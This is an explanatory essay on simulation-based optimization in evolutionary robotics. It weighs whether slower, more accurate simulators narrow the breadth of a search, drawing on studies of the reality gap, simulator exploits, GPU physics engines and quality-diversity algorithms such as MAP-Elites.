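# The cost of accurate simulation and the breadth of search

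## Why accurate simulation might narrow a search

Simulation-based optimization is a design method that uses two computer programs. The optimizer proposes many possible designs, called candidates. The simulator uses a model of the relevant physics to calculate each candidate's score, a number that rates how well it would perform, so nobody has to build it. Engineers have used the method to design wing sections and lenses. In evolutionary robotics, which applies the mechanism of natural selection to produce robot bodies and controllers, most published experiments run entirely in simulation.

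An engineer can choose a crude, quick simulator or a detailed, slow one. The choice affects how far the engineer can trust the scores and how many candidates the optimizer can evaluate before the time or money runs out. By one line of reasoning, the second effect can outweigh the first.

### Evolving a gait

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) worked with a small four-legged robot. It has eight motors, two per leg, and each motor swings back and forth in a sine wave. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determine the whole gait. One sets the posture around which the legs swing, and the other sets how wide they swing. A candidate is a pair of these numbers, and its score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

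An evolutionary optimizer starts with a handful of random pairs. For each pair, the simulator advances a virtual robot through many short time steps, computing at each step how the motors, gravity and the ground affect the body, and then reports how far the robot travelled. Scoring one candidate once, in a simulator or a physical test, is called an evaluation. The optimizer then keeps the pairs that travelled farther and drops the others (selection), and copies the survivors with slight random changes (variation). The simulator scores the copies, and the loop repeats until the experimenter stops it.

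The loop uses only scores, with no explanation of why a gait works, so it needs many of them. With two parameters, it is still possible to map the whole space, as Mouret and his co-authors did with 5,500 trials on the physical robot and 5,500 in the simulator. Most controllers have far more parameters. The six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) has a gait with 36 parameters. Even ten settings for each would give 10<sup>36</sup> combinations, and their search sampled 40 million.

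Running the simulator takes nearly all of a search's time, as Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) observe of their field in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, because copying and altering a list of numbers takes almost none. Evaluations are therefore the scarce resource. Let *B* be the search's budget, meaning the total computing time, money or physical tests available. If each evaluation uses *c* of that budget, the optimizer can evaluate *n* = *B*/*c* candidates. The 40 million evaluations of the six-legged robot took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, or about 33 a second. A simulator ten times slower would have completed only 4 million in the same time.

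Testing on the physical robot is usually worse. A robot can't walk faster than real time, and it wears out and breaks, particularly when the optimizer keeps testing bad gaits. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites a wheeled robot that needed 65 hours to complete 100 rounds of the loop, even though the task was only to avoid obstacles.

The breadth of a search is how many different kinds of candidate it has tried, which can be small even when the number of candidates is large. An optimizer can use a million evaluations refining one trot. Cully and his colleagues wanted breadth, so they ran a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type instead of one overall winner. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each of the six feet touched the ground. The final archive held about 13,000 gaits, or one for roughly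 every 3,000 evaluations.

### When the score is wrong

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's output matches the real quantity it stands for. Jakobi distinguishes two reasons why it is never perfect. A simulator includes only some features of the world, and it represents even those slightly inaccurately.

In ordinary engineering, a slightly wrong model is often good enough because the engineer knows roughly where it fails and avoids those cases. An optimizer runs without this knowledge, and Mouret and colleagues write that optimization algorithms have "no reason to avoid exploiting every badly modeled phenomena" that raises performance. An exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a simulator error and fails without it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of unexpected results from researchers' own accounts. In one,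 simulated soft-bodied creatures drifted along because a coarse time step let them sink into the floor and the simulator then pushed them out.

The same collection contains results of a better sort, such as two-wheeled robots that reached a light by spinning towards it, a method that proved sturdier than the steering the experimenters had in mind. A solution that the experimenters did not expect, and that still works under accurate simulation or in reality, is a valid surprise. (Surprise is a fact about the experimenter, of course, and a different experimenter might have seen it coming.)

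The reality gap is the difference between a candidate's performance in simulation and in the physical world. Over ten runs, the four-legged robot's best gait in simulation covered 1,294 mm on average, but the same gaits on the physical robot averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. Most of the gap came from slipping feet, which the simulator modelled poorly, and from unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly.

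### The argument against accuracy

The obvious remedy is a better simulator. The case for hesitating runs as follows.

1. Greater accuracy costs more per evaluation.
2. The budget is fixed, so the optimizer tries fewer candidates.
3. Fewer candidates means less variety among the solutions it finds.
4. Some of the lost variety would have been valid and valuable.
5. Avoiding exploits is worth less than the variety given up.

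If all five hold, then past some point a more accurate simulator makes the search worse, even though each score is more trustworthy.

People who build these systems largely agree on the early premises. In an early paper, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey describe choosing their simulator's level of detail by intuition, while trying to keep the computing demands from becoming excessive. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) treats the realism of any simulator as the result of a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret come closest to combining premises 1 to 3 in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017). They call the number of evaluations that a quality-diversity search needs immense, and give a figure of twenty million for the six-legged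 robot, half of what its own experimenters reported. They point out that this is unrealistic in aerodynamics, where one evaluation can take hours. At one hour each, twenty million evaluations would take a single machine about 2,300 years.

They nevertheless kept the compute-intensive evaluation rather than concluding that aerodynamicists should use cruder physics. They ran it rarely and used a surrogate model, a statistical model fitted to past evaluations, to predict the scores of untried candidates. One can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on premises 4 and 5. Losing variety does no harm if the lost candidates were near-duplicates or gaits that would have led to a fall.

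### The opposing argument

The case for accuracy starts from the same scarcity of evaluations. Its premises, numbered on from the first five, are these.

6. Every simulator has errors, and a cheap one usually has more of them.
7. An optimizer selects for score, so it selects errors that raise the score along with real merit, and the more candidates it tries, the likelier it is to come across such an error.
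8. What the engineer takes away from the search is the winner.
9. If the winner is an exploit, the whole budget has bought nothing, however many candidates it paid for.

On this view, an evaluation that takes little compute saves nothing in practice if it leads the search to a useless result. Finding a gait that walks after a thousand tries is better than trying a million gaits and ending up with one that only twitches in place.

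The four-legged robot is good evidence for this side. The best gait available on the physical robot would have covered about 1,500 mm, but the average winner from simulation covered little more than a quarter of that. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the floor, about as well as hand-tuned gaits, so the simulator wasn't bad everywhere. The search could have found these good gaits, but picking the top score in simulation led to worse ones.

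The two maps of 5,500 trials are also evidence against premise 4. The simulator had four main regions of high-scoring gaits, while the robot seemed to have only one that mattered, and the two maps agreed on high scores in just one small zone. Much of the variety in the simulator therefore didn't exist on the robot. This is one robot with two parameters, and a larger design space might look quite different, but it shows that we can't assume breadth measured in a simulator is real.

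Some simple arithmetic shows how the two arguments meet. Let *q* be the chance that the winner is an exploit, and *v* the average worth of the winner when it is not. Suppose that an exploit is worth nothing and that nobody checks the winner before relying on it. Then a search is worth (1 − *q*)*v* on average, and the cheap simulator is the better buy only if

*v*<sub>cheap</sub> / *v*<sub>accurate</sub> > (1 − *q*<sub>accurate</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>cheap</sub>).

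If, hypothetically, the winner is an exploit 10% of the time with the accurate simulator and 60% of the time with the cheap one, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The wider search must then find valid winners more than twice as valuable. As *q*<sub>cheap</sub> approaches 1, no amount of breadth is enough. Premises 3 and 4 are about *v* and premises 6 and 7 are about *q*, so the comparison requires both pairs.

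Both suppositions can be disputed. Exploits have some value because they expose bugs that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator, and Lehman and colleagues count this as a benefit to research. Exploits are also often easy to spot. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis mention simulated robots that explode and shoot off at high speed, which is clearly not walking. Greater accuracy also does not bring *q* down to zero. According to *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018), even simulators that were not designed for speed can be too inaccurate for their results to carry over directly to hardware.

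### What would count as evidence

Premise 1 can be tested by running the same gaits through several simulators and on the robot, then recording each simulator's time and error. The premise could fail in two ways. A slower simulator might be no more accurate: Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three physics engines over the years, found the newest faster than the other two, and got no notable gain in accuracy from any of them. Or a fast simulator might be accurate where accuracy matters. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a very fast simulator for an eight-legged robot that resembles reality only while the robot is walking properly. The simulator doesn't model tangled legs or a dragging belly, because a successful gait involves neither.

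That simulator's designer had to decide beforehand what successful walking looks like, and Jakobi notes that such modelling choices affect which strategies can evolve at all. A gait that made clever use of the belly, for example, could never have scored well. A simulator that needs little computation can therefore also narrow a search, by ruling out kinds of solution in advance, and a fair test of premise 3 has to include that loss along with the loss from fewer evaluations.

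The direct test of premise 3 is to run one search algorithm in one simulator with different numbers of evaluations and count the behavioural types in the archive each time. The algorithm has to stay the same because variety depends on how a search picks its candidates as well as on how many it can evaluate. On a wing-section problem, Gaier and colleagues report that a different algorithm found better designs in every category than an ordinary quality-diversity search, with several orders of magnitude fewer evaluations.

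Premise 2 is less certain than it looks because a team can increase its computing budget. Evaluations are independent, so a team with a slower simulator can rent more computers and try as many candidates in the same two weeks. A record of what teams do when their simulator slows down would help test this premise. The budget should also include people's time. Mataric and Cliff, whose 1996 critique Jakobi was answering, warned that a sufficiently careful simulator could take more time to write than it would save.

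Premise 4 is harder to test. Somebody has to take the solutions that only the larger search found, test them in an accurate simulator or on hardware, and count how many still work. Collected stories can't replace that count. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions for being striking, so the collection shows that valid surprises happen but gives very little evidence of how often. Some of the best-known cases haven't passed the test either. In their account, the six-legged robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows did so only in simulation.

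An obvious way to test premises 5 and 9 is to give two searches the same amount of compute, one with a fast, rough simulator and one with an accurate simulator, and try their results on hardware. The outcome will depend on what the engineer wants. Premise 8 suits someone who needs a single gait and will build it without testing it first. It doesn't suit the work of Cully and colleagues, who gave a damaged robot a whole archive of gaits computed for an undamaged one and let it try them on the floor until one worked, which took a median of eight trials. There, a gait that exploits a flaw in the simulator leads to one failed trial.

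## What accuracy costs

Premise 1 is that greater accuracy requires more resources per evaluation. Accuracy is a single quantity in this premise, but engineers use the word "fidelity" for at least four things, each with its own resource requirements: numerical resolution, the physical effects a simulator includes, the realism of its sensors, and how far it averages out random noise.

### Four kinds of fidelity

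Numerical resolution is how finely a simulator divides space and time. A simulator of airflow fills the space around a wing with small cells and computes the pressure and velocity in every cell at every time step. If an engineer halves the width of the cells in a three-dimensional grid, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. The engineer usually has to halve the time step too, because many methods become unstable if a disturbance can cross more than about one cell in a single step. With twice as many steps, the simulation takes about 16 times as much computation.

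The accuracy gained from smaller cells depends on the method. In a method of order *p*, the error shrinks in proportion to *h*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *h* is the cell width, while the amount of computation grows in proportion to 1/*h*<sup>4</sup>. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 10<sup>4/*p*</sup> times as much computation, which is 10,000 times as much for a first-order method, 100 times for a second-order one and 10 times for a fourth-order one.

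Simulators also differ in the physics they include. *Finding Efficient Trade-offs in Multi-Fidelity Response Surface Modeling* (van Rijn, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of wing sections. An engineer can save time by using a coarser grid, or by switching from a Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes simulation, which includes friction in the air and approximates turbulence, to a potential flow solver, which leaves both out. A finer grid brings the potential flow solver's result closer to the exact answer for air without friction, but can't correct for the missing friction.

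Leaving physics out of a simulation often biases the score in one direction. In *solar*, Andrés-Thió, Audet and colleagues (2024) present a simulator of a power plant in which mirrors focus sunlight on a tower. The simulator treats the sun as a single distant point and the mirrors as perfectly flat and perfectly aimed, so they warn that it may overestimate a real plant's performance.

The simulator also has to produce the sensor readings that a robot's controller acts on. Four infrared readings take little computation, but a camera image can require calculating the brightness of every pixel at every step. Jakobi reduced this work for a robot that hung from a gantry and looked through a camera. He had evolution select which pixels each controller would read. The image was a disc 40 pixels across, or about 1,250 pixels, but a typical controller used three, so the simulator had to calculate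 only those three.

Random noise is the remaining source of error. Many simulators vary the sensor readings or the starting position, so the same candidate gets a different score each time. Averaging *k* runs divides the random error by √*k*, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. In *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot that had to take two correct turns in a maze. They scored each candidate 40 times, so one search, with 100 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds, needed about 4 million simulated runs. The evolved controllers solved the maze 87% of the time on average. With 40 runs, the standard error for an 87% success rate is about 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,100 runs.

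Averaging reduces only random error. Users of the solar plant simulator can ask for more replications, which reduce the variance and lengthen the run, but these would not remove an overestimate that comes from assuming perfectly aimed mirrors.

These increases in computation multiply. Halving the cell size and averaging four runs instead of one takes about 64 times as much computation per evaluation, so the computation that could evaluate a million candidates can now evaluate only about 15,600.

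### Better methods

So premise 1 holds if an engineer keeps the same method and raises its accuracy settings, but a different method can be both faster and more accurate.

To simulate motion, a program has to calculate speeds and positions from their rates of change. Euler's method, the simplest, computes the rate at the start of a time step and assumes that it stays constant until the end. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method computes the rate four times per step (at the start, twice in the middle and at the end) and takes a weighted average, so each step takes about four times as much computing. The test case here is a trolley that starts with a speed of 1 and loses speed at a rate equal to its current speed (d*v*/d*t* = −*v*). After one unit of time, its exact speed is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The table compares the two methods' errors after the same number of rate calculations, a fair proxy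 for equal computing time.

| Rate calculations | Error, Euler | Error, Runge-Kutta |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.024 | 0.00029 |
| 40 | 0.0046 | 0.00000033 |
| 80 | 0.0023 | 0.00000002 |

Doubling the calculations from 40 to 80 halves Euler's error and divides the Runge-Kutta error by about 16. Euler's method would need roughly 550,000 steps to match Runge-Kutta's accuracy with 40 calculations.

Some integration methods gain accuracy by assuming that forces change smoothly. They lose most of that gain when a foot strikes the floor partway through a time step, because the force jumps. Legged robots and robotic hands make and break contact constantly, so the way a simulator handles contact often matters more than its integration method.

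Extra computation may not make simulated contact any more accurate. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that test robot controllers in simulation. In one trial, the robot placed a can correctly inside a basket, and the physics engine, PhysX, then threw it out at 22 metres per second. PhysX had computed an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two were not touching, and had removed the whole overlap in a single time step.

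Zhou and his colleagues then tried 300 resting positions without a robot, and in PhysX the can flew out of the basket in 91% of them. Raising the number of solver iterations, a standard way to spend more computing time on contact, lowered the figure only to 90% and nearly doubled the can's exit speed. The cause was a fixed threshold in the collision code, which mishandled small pieces of wall. With a smaller threshold, which adds practically no computing time, the false contacts disappeared and one controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, compared with 89 before.

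### Modelling only what the task needs

Jakobi's minimal simulations, the method behind the fast simulator for the eight-legged robot, save time by modeling only the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, and those only roughly. The designer chooses these interactions, which Jakobi calls the base set, and fills in everything else with whatever is quickest to compute. Jakobi calls these fillers implementation aspects, and a controller that came to rely on one would probably fail on the real robot.

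To prevent that, the simulator changes the fillers at random from one trial to the next, so widely that ignoring them is the only practical strategy. It also varies the base set slightly, which forces controllers to tolerate errors in the rough model. Each candidate's score is its average over several trials, so a controller that relies on a chance feature of one trial does badly in the others. The variation has to be between trials. In earlier experiments that Jakobi describes, every trial contained the same unrealistically strong noise, and evolution produced controllers that used the noise and failed on the real robot.

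Jakobi's first test was a T-maze. A small wheeled robot drove past a light, and at the junction it had to turn towards the side the light had been on. Jakobi simulated an endless corridor instead of the maze, because the robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm and give the same readings in both almost everywhere. At the junction, the program turned the robot by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. This put a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so the program randomized the readings from that stretch of wall.

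The simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It simulated more than 17 months of robot time in about 4 hours on a 1990s workstation, roughly 3,000 times faster than real time. On the real robot, the resulting controller completed the task in all 60 trials.

The gantry robot had a harder task: it had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square under lamps that flashed on and off. Jakobi let a pixel on a dark wall take any brightness from 0 to 13, and a pixel on either shape 14 or 15, instead of modelling the lamps. After about 12 hours, which covered three years of simulated time, the search produced a controller that succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. An earlier team had evolved controllers for this task on the gantry itself, which ruled out simulation error. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable light and failed completely under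 the flashing lamps. Jakobi also changed the neural network and the search algorithm, so the difference can't be credited to the simulation alone, but it suggests that varying the conditions can help more than reproducing one set of conditions perfectly. The eight-legged robot is weaker evidence, because Jakobi states that its controllers worked in reality but gives no measurements.

The method also has drawbacks. In the T-maze and gantry experiments, each evaluation took eight or ten trials. Controllers that cope with so much variation are harder to find, and when Jakobi tried the earlier team's neural network on the gantry task, repeated runs produced no reliable controller. He also concedes that for many robots, the physics that matters for success may be neither obvious in advance nor simpler than the rest.

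Duarte and colleagues restricted the robot's actions instead of its sensors. Their controllers could only choose between following a wall, turning left and turning right, using routines that already worked on the real robot. A simple two-dimensional simulator was then good enough. The five best controllers solved the maze in 98% of simulated runs and in 76 of 80 real ones. But the restriction excluded some faster solutions. Controllers that drove the wheels directly could cut corners, which was impossible with fixed 90-degree turns.

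Robot-learning researchers now use domain randomization, which is closely related to Jakobi's method. They usually start from a general physics engine and, for each training run, draw quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength or lighting at random from chosen ranges. The controller has to work across all these variations, and researchers hope it will then work in the real world too. Random colours and textures correspond to Jakobi's fillers, since they teach the controller to ignore appearance, while modest changes in friction or mass correspond to his variation of the base set. *Morphological Wobbling Can Help Robots Learn* (2022) cites his method as an early example of perturbing a robot's task or environment, and applies the same idea to the robot's own size, mass and strength while it learns. Randomization doesn't make a single simulation noticeably slower, but it takes more trials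 to find a controller that works under many conditions.

### The doubt of 2017

After reviewing twenty years of such work, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis did not expect simulators ever to be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to cross the reality gap easily. They had been disappointed by three physics engines, and they noted that some effects, such as aerodynamics, are hard to add to a simulator. They had also tried two fuller simulation packages, Gazebo and V-REP, and found that the overhead made them too slow.

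The four-legged robot's simulator was badly wrong about the gait it scored highest, but not about every gait. A search that used physical tests to learn where the simulator was wrong found good gaits for which it was off by less than 10%, without any correction to the simulator.

In 2017, these researchers ran their simulators on ordinary processors. Many robotics groups have since moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which apply the same instruction to thousands of numbers at once. *mjlab* (2026) describes MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of the widely used MuJoCo physics engine. One data structure holds the states of thousands of separate simulations, and the program advances them all together. This suits evolution well because each evaluation is independent of the others.

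*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robotic hands, lists 150,000 steps per second for the simulator Isaac Gym, with 16,384 copies of a hand on one GPU. Each hand advances only about nine steps per second, so the high total comes entirely from the number of copies. If a trial took 1,000 steps, the simulator would complete 150 trials per second, compared with about 33 evaluations per second for the six-legged robot of Cully and his colleagues.

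The survey reports that Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, runs at more than 900,000 frames per second on eight GPUs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Isaac Gym's, because it includes the time spent training the controller, while Isaac Gym's covers only the simulation. The survey also notes that *Isaac Lab* (2025) gives no physics time step or number of solver iterations for any task. Those settings largely determine the numerical resolution, so without them we can infer little from the speed about how much accuracy slows the simulation.

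High speed also affects the choice of algorithm. Many simulators for ordinary processors correct contacts one after another, each using the results of the one before. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that GPU simulators either correct all contacts at once from the old values or process together only contacts that share no body. Correcting everything at once is easy to run in parallel but generally needs more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

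In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared GPU simulators with a real collision. They rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes 16 times, each time recording where the cubes lay after five seconds. They then simulated the collision using measured masses and friction, and paired simulated cubes with real ones to minimize the average distance between them. The two best simulators, ManiSkill and MJX (another GPU version of MuJoCo), had average distances of 2.52 cm and 3.97 cm. Part of this error may come from variation among the real trials, which no single prediction could match.

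Zhang and colleagues also found that some GPU simulators gave different results from identical starting conditions. Thousands of parallel calculations can finish in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and collisions amplify these small differences. Getting a steady score from such a simulator requires averaging more runs, which cancels some of the speed gained by using it.

A simulator that does well in one test may not do well in another. ManiSkill, the most accurate simulator in the cube test, uses the same underlying software, SAPIEN with PhysX, as the benchmark in which the can flew out of the basket. But after Zhou and colleagues repaired the engine, the simulated ranking of five controllers followed their ranking on a real robot. An optimizer mostly needs the ranking to be right, so this is evidence against the stronger reading of the 2017 doubt, although five controllers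 is a very small sample. Simulators are now fast enough for evolution with rigid robots in simple scenes, but whether they are accurate enough still depends on which contacts the task involves.

### Does faster hardware remove the trade-off?

A faster computer speeds up the less accurate simulator as well as the accurate one. If both run 1,000 times faster, one accurate evaluation still takes as much computing time as the same number of less accurate ones. The gain in accuracy is also smaller than the gain in speed. If computing time is proportional to 1/*h*<sup>4</sup>, where *h* is the cell width, 1,000 times the computing power allows cells about 5.6 times narrower. If it is all used for repeated runs instead, it reduces random error by a factor of about 32.

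In practice the ratio changes, because some methods suit GPUs better than others. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compares simulators on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with collisions between the robot's own parts switched on. MJX checks all 502 pairs of parts that might collide at every step. MuJoCo Warp first discards the pairs that are far apart, and it runs 17 to 50 times faster. Much of the computation that self-collision seemed to require was therefore due to an inefficient check.

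Some of the speed comes from leaving things out. GPU programs often reserve a fixed amount of memory for contacts, and reserving less saves work. The G1 task in MuJoCo Playground, a popular collection of robot tasks, originally reserved room for 8 contacts per robot. *LocoMuJoCo* raised the limit to 16 for its comparison, because a robot standing still already uses all 8. With the original setting, the simulator has no room for the extra contacts when a robot also puts a hand on the floor. Fast physics can exclude a kind of solution before the search begins, as with Jakobi's eight-legged robot, but here the cause is a memory setting that a user might never look at.

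Harder tasks also slow simulators down. *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, reports that MuJoCo Warp fell to 1.71 frames per second with 50 humanoids in one scene, while its own simulator reached 1,015 on an ordinary processor. Developers tend to choose tests that favor their own product, and GPU simulators work best with many small, separate scenes. Still, a team that moves from one robot on a flat floor to a crowded room can lose most of the speed it gained from the hardware.

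A team doesn't have to use the extra speed this way. If it keeps the same task, each new generation of hardware lets it run more evaluations in the accurate simulator. The faster simulator will still allow many times more, but that only matters if the additional evaluations would help the search find something new.

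## What fewer evaluations do to the variety of solutions found

Suppose a more accurate simulator cuts a search from a million candidates to 100,000. If premise 3 is right, the search will find a smaller variety of solutions. The size of the drop depends on how rare the missing solutions are and on how the optimizer picks its candidates.

### Measuring breadth

The easiest figure to record is the number of evaluations spent, but a search can spend most of them on near-copies.

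Quality-diversity searches allow better measures of variety. Before the search starts, the experimenter picks a few features of behaviour, such as the share of time each foot spends on the ground, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell in a grid, and each cell can hold one candidate. Coverage is the share of cells that the search has filled, so a search that has filled 300 of 625 cells has a coverage of 48%.

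The QD-score (QD for quality-diversity) is the sum of the scores of the candidates in the archive, with an empty cell counting as zero. It rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a better candidate for a filled one. An archive of 100 candidates that score 0.9 each has a QD-score of 90, and so does an archive of 180 candidates that score 0.5 each, although the second covers nearly twice as many cells.

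Both measures depend on the features the experimenter chose to define the grid. If the features describe only the feet, a gait that swings the body in a new way may fall in a cell that an ordinary gait already occupies, and coverage stays the same. Coverage therefore doesn't count new behavior that the features don't describe.

### The odds of finding something rare

Suppose that a behaviour turns up in a fraction *r* of all possible candidates, and that the search draws its candidates independently and at random. One draw misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

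1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the behaviour turns up once in 20,000 candidates, the probability of finding it is about 5% with 1,000 evaluations, 39% with 10,000, and 99% with 100,000. A simulator that is ten times slower therefore greatly lowers the chance of finding it if it reduces 10,000 evaluations to 1,000, but barely changes that chance if it reduces a million to 100,000. A 95% chance requires about 3/*r* evaluations, where *r* is the fraction of candidates that show the behaviour, or about 60,000 in this example.

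Summing this formula over all the cells, each with its own *r*, gives the expected number of cells filled. Even a small search finds the common behaviours, so running fewer evaluations mainly removes the rare ones.

Real optimizers don't draw candidates independently, though. They alter candidates that have already done well, so *r* changes during the search. It can rise, because a robot that hops badly is a much better starting point for a good hop than a random controller is. It can also fall if a greedy optimizer keeps only the highest scorers, because its new candidates soon all become slight variations on one design. If none of those variations can produce the rare behaviour, *r* is practically zero from then on, and another 100,000 evaluations won't help.

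A search can use many evaluations and still find only one good design. In their wing-section experiment, Gaier and colleagues compared their own method with CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that looks for a single best solution. CMA-ES needed about 1,000 evaluations to come close to the best design in one cell of their grid. To get one good design for each of the 577 cells that could hold a valid design, they had to run it 577 times, using more than half a million evaluations in total.

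### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, the most widely used quality-diversity algorithm, avoids this narrowing by changing which candidates compete with each other. It works as follows.

1. Evaluate a batch of random candidates. The simulator returns each candidate's score and its behavioural features.
2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best one, called the elite.
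3. Pick one of the elites at random, regardless of its score, and make a copy with small random changes.
4. Evaluate the copy and find its cell.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the elite there, and otherwise discard it. Then go back to step 3.

A clumsy hopping gait stays in the archive until a better hopping gait is found for its cell, even if every walking gait in the archive is faster. While it is there, it can become the parent of a better hopping gait or of a solution in a neighbouring cell.

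*BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) compared MAP-Elites with a method that spreads its candidates evenly over the design space and ignores their scores. Each method had 50,000 evaluations to fill 625 cells with positions of a simulated robot arm. MAP-Elites reached a QD-score of 493, and the other method reached 267. On a simpler problem, where the two design parameters were also the two features, the other method did slightly better, because every cell was equally easy to reach and a search gained nothing from building on its earlier finds.

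Their results include the direct test of premise 3, because they also ran MAP-Elites with a small budget of 1,000 evaluations for the 100-cell grids and 1,250 for the finer ones. Each QD-score is an average over 100 runs.

| Problem | Cells | QD-score, small budget | QD-score, 50,000 evaluations | Small budget as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 100 | 50 | 84 | 60% |
| Robot arm | 625 | 140 | 493 | 28% |
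| Robot arm | 2,500 | 196 | 1,742 | 11% |
| Wing section | 100 | 206 | 334 | 62% |
| Wing section | 625 | 293 | 2,059 | 14% |

Premise 3 holds in every row, but the size of the loss depends on how finely the experimenter divides behaviour into cells. An engineer who wants a few clearly different designs loses much less than one who wants thousands. Some of the loss is in quality, since the QD-score combines quality with coverage. On the arm with 625 cells, MAP-Elites was only starting to fill the whole grid after 10,000 evaluations.

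Searches in robotics are often far larger. The six-legged robot's archive, for example, took tens of millions of evaluations. At that scale, running a tenth as many evaluations may lose little variety, unless the behaviours that matter are extremely rare.

### Accuracy by repetition

Noise allows a clean test of premises 2 and 3 together, because a team knows exactly how many candidates it gives up for added accuracy. If it averages 32 runs per candidate, it can evaluate only one thirty-second as many candidates on the same budget.

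Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared search algorithms on four simulated robots. For an arm and a six-legged robot, they added random noise to the scores and features. For a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Ant, both controlled by neural networks, they varied the joints' starting positions and speeds. They gave each algorithm a fixed number of evaluations per round, from 256 to 16,384, and ran it for 2,000 or 3,000 rounds. With 1,024 evaluations per round, ordinary MAP-Elites could try 1,024 new candidates, while a version that evaluated each candidate 32 times could try only 32.

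Their timings show that the trade-off in premise 2 applies only once the hardware is fully used. They ran everything on a single graphics processor. Going from 256 to 4,096 evaluations per round did not make ordinary MAP-Elites take any longer to converge. At 16,384, it took longer on all three tasks that needed a physics simulator, because the processor had reached its limit. A team with idle hardware can therefore repeat its runs without giving up any candidates.

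Flageat and Cully evaluated every stored candidate another 512 times to measure the archives' true quality. They then built a corrected archive from the median scores and features and calculated its QD-score.

MAP-Elites filled its archive with lucky candidates when it evaluated each one only once. A mediocre candidate that gets one very high score takes over its cell, and only a luckier or truly better one can replace it. Luck also affects the measured features. A robot that behaves erratically lands in a different cell each time, so its offspring can occupy several cells without behaving reliably in any of them, and the archive looks broader than it is. On the walker, ordinary MAP-Elites got a lower corrected QD-score than a version that generated every candidate from scratch at random, so noise had more than cancelled the benefit of building on earlier finds.

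Repeating every evaluation helped surprisingly little. With 256 evaluations per round, enough for eight new candidates, it did worse than single evaluations. On the six-legged robot and Ant it did about as well as single evaluations, but it filled fewer cells than the other methods. Flageat and Cully also tried 64, 128 and 256 repeats, and 32 gave the best results on average. Their explanation is that early walkers are nearly always unreliable. A controller that walks once and then falls over the next few times gets a poor average and never enters the archive, although it might have been the ancestor of a good walker. If they are right, accuracy can narrow a search by rejecting useful intermediate candidates, which premises 2 and 3 don't cover, as well as by reducing the number tried.

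A larger budget may soften this effect. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, gave both methods 430 million evaluations on Ant, nearly nine times as many as in Flageat and Cully's largest runs. The version with 32 repeats reached a corrected QD-score of 307, against 118 for single evaluations. Other differences between the two studies' set-ups may also have contributed, but the result fits the formula for rare behaviours. After hundreds of millions of evaluations, another candidate adds little, so further evaluations are more useful for scoring existing candidates reliably.

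### Checking candidates after they enter

Several newer methods let unreliable candidates into the archive and check them later. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Extract-ME, which reserves a quarter of each round's evaluations for candidates already in the archive. In a round of 128 evaluations, 96 go to new candidates and 32 to old ones. The algorithm removes the old candidates from their cells, runs them again, updates their estimates using all their results so far, and puts them back wherever they now belong. Each cell also holds up to seven reserves, so it doesn't go empty when its elite moves to another cell.

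On versions of the same four tasks, with 1,024 evaluations per round, Extract-ME did at least as well as the best rival on every task and beat all of them on Ant. A rival that decided case by case how often to re-run a candidate used so many evaluations on checking that it explored poorly on the harder tasks. Another re-ran the entire archive every round, so it couldn't work on the six-legged robot or Ant, where re-running two candidates in each of 1,024 cells would have needed 2,048 evaluations.

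Grillotti and colleagues instead repair an archive after the search has finished. Their method, ARIA, takes one stored candidate at a time and evaluates thousands of slightly altered copies. It ranks copies that land in the intended cell above those that miss, and ranks the copies inside the cell by score. It then shifts the candidate's parameters towards the better copies and repeats the process up to 100 times. After treating every candidate, it uses the same procedure to move copies into neighbouring empty cells.

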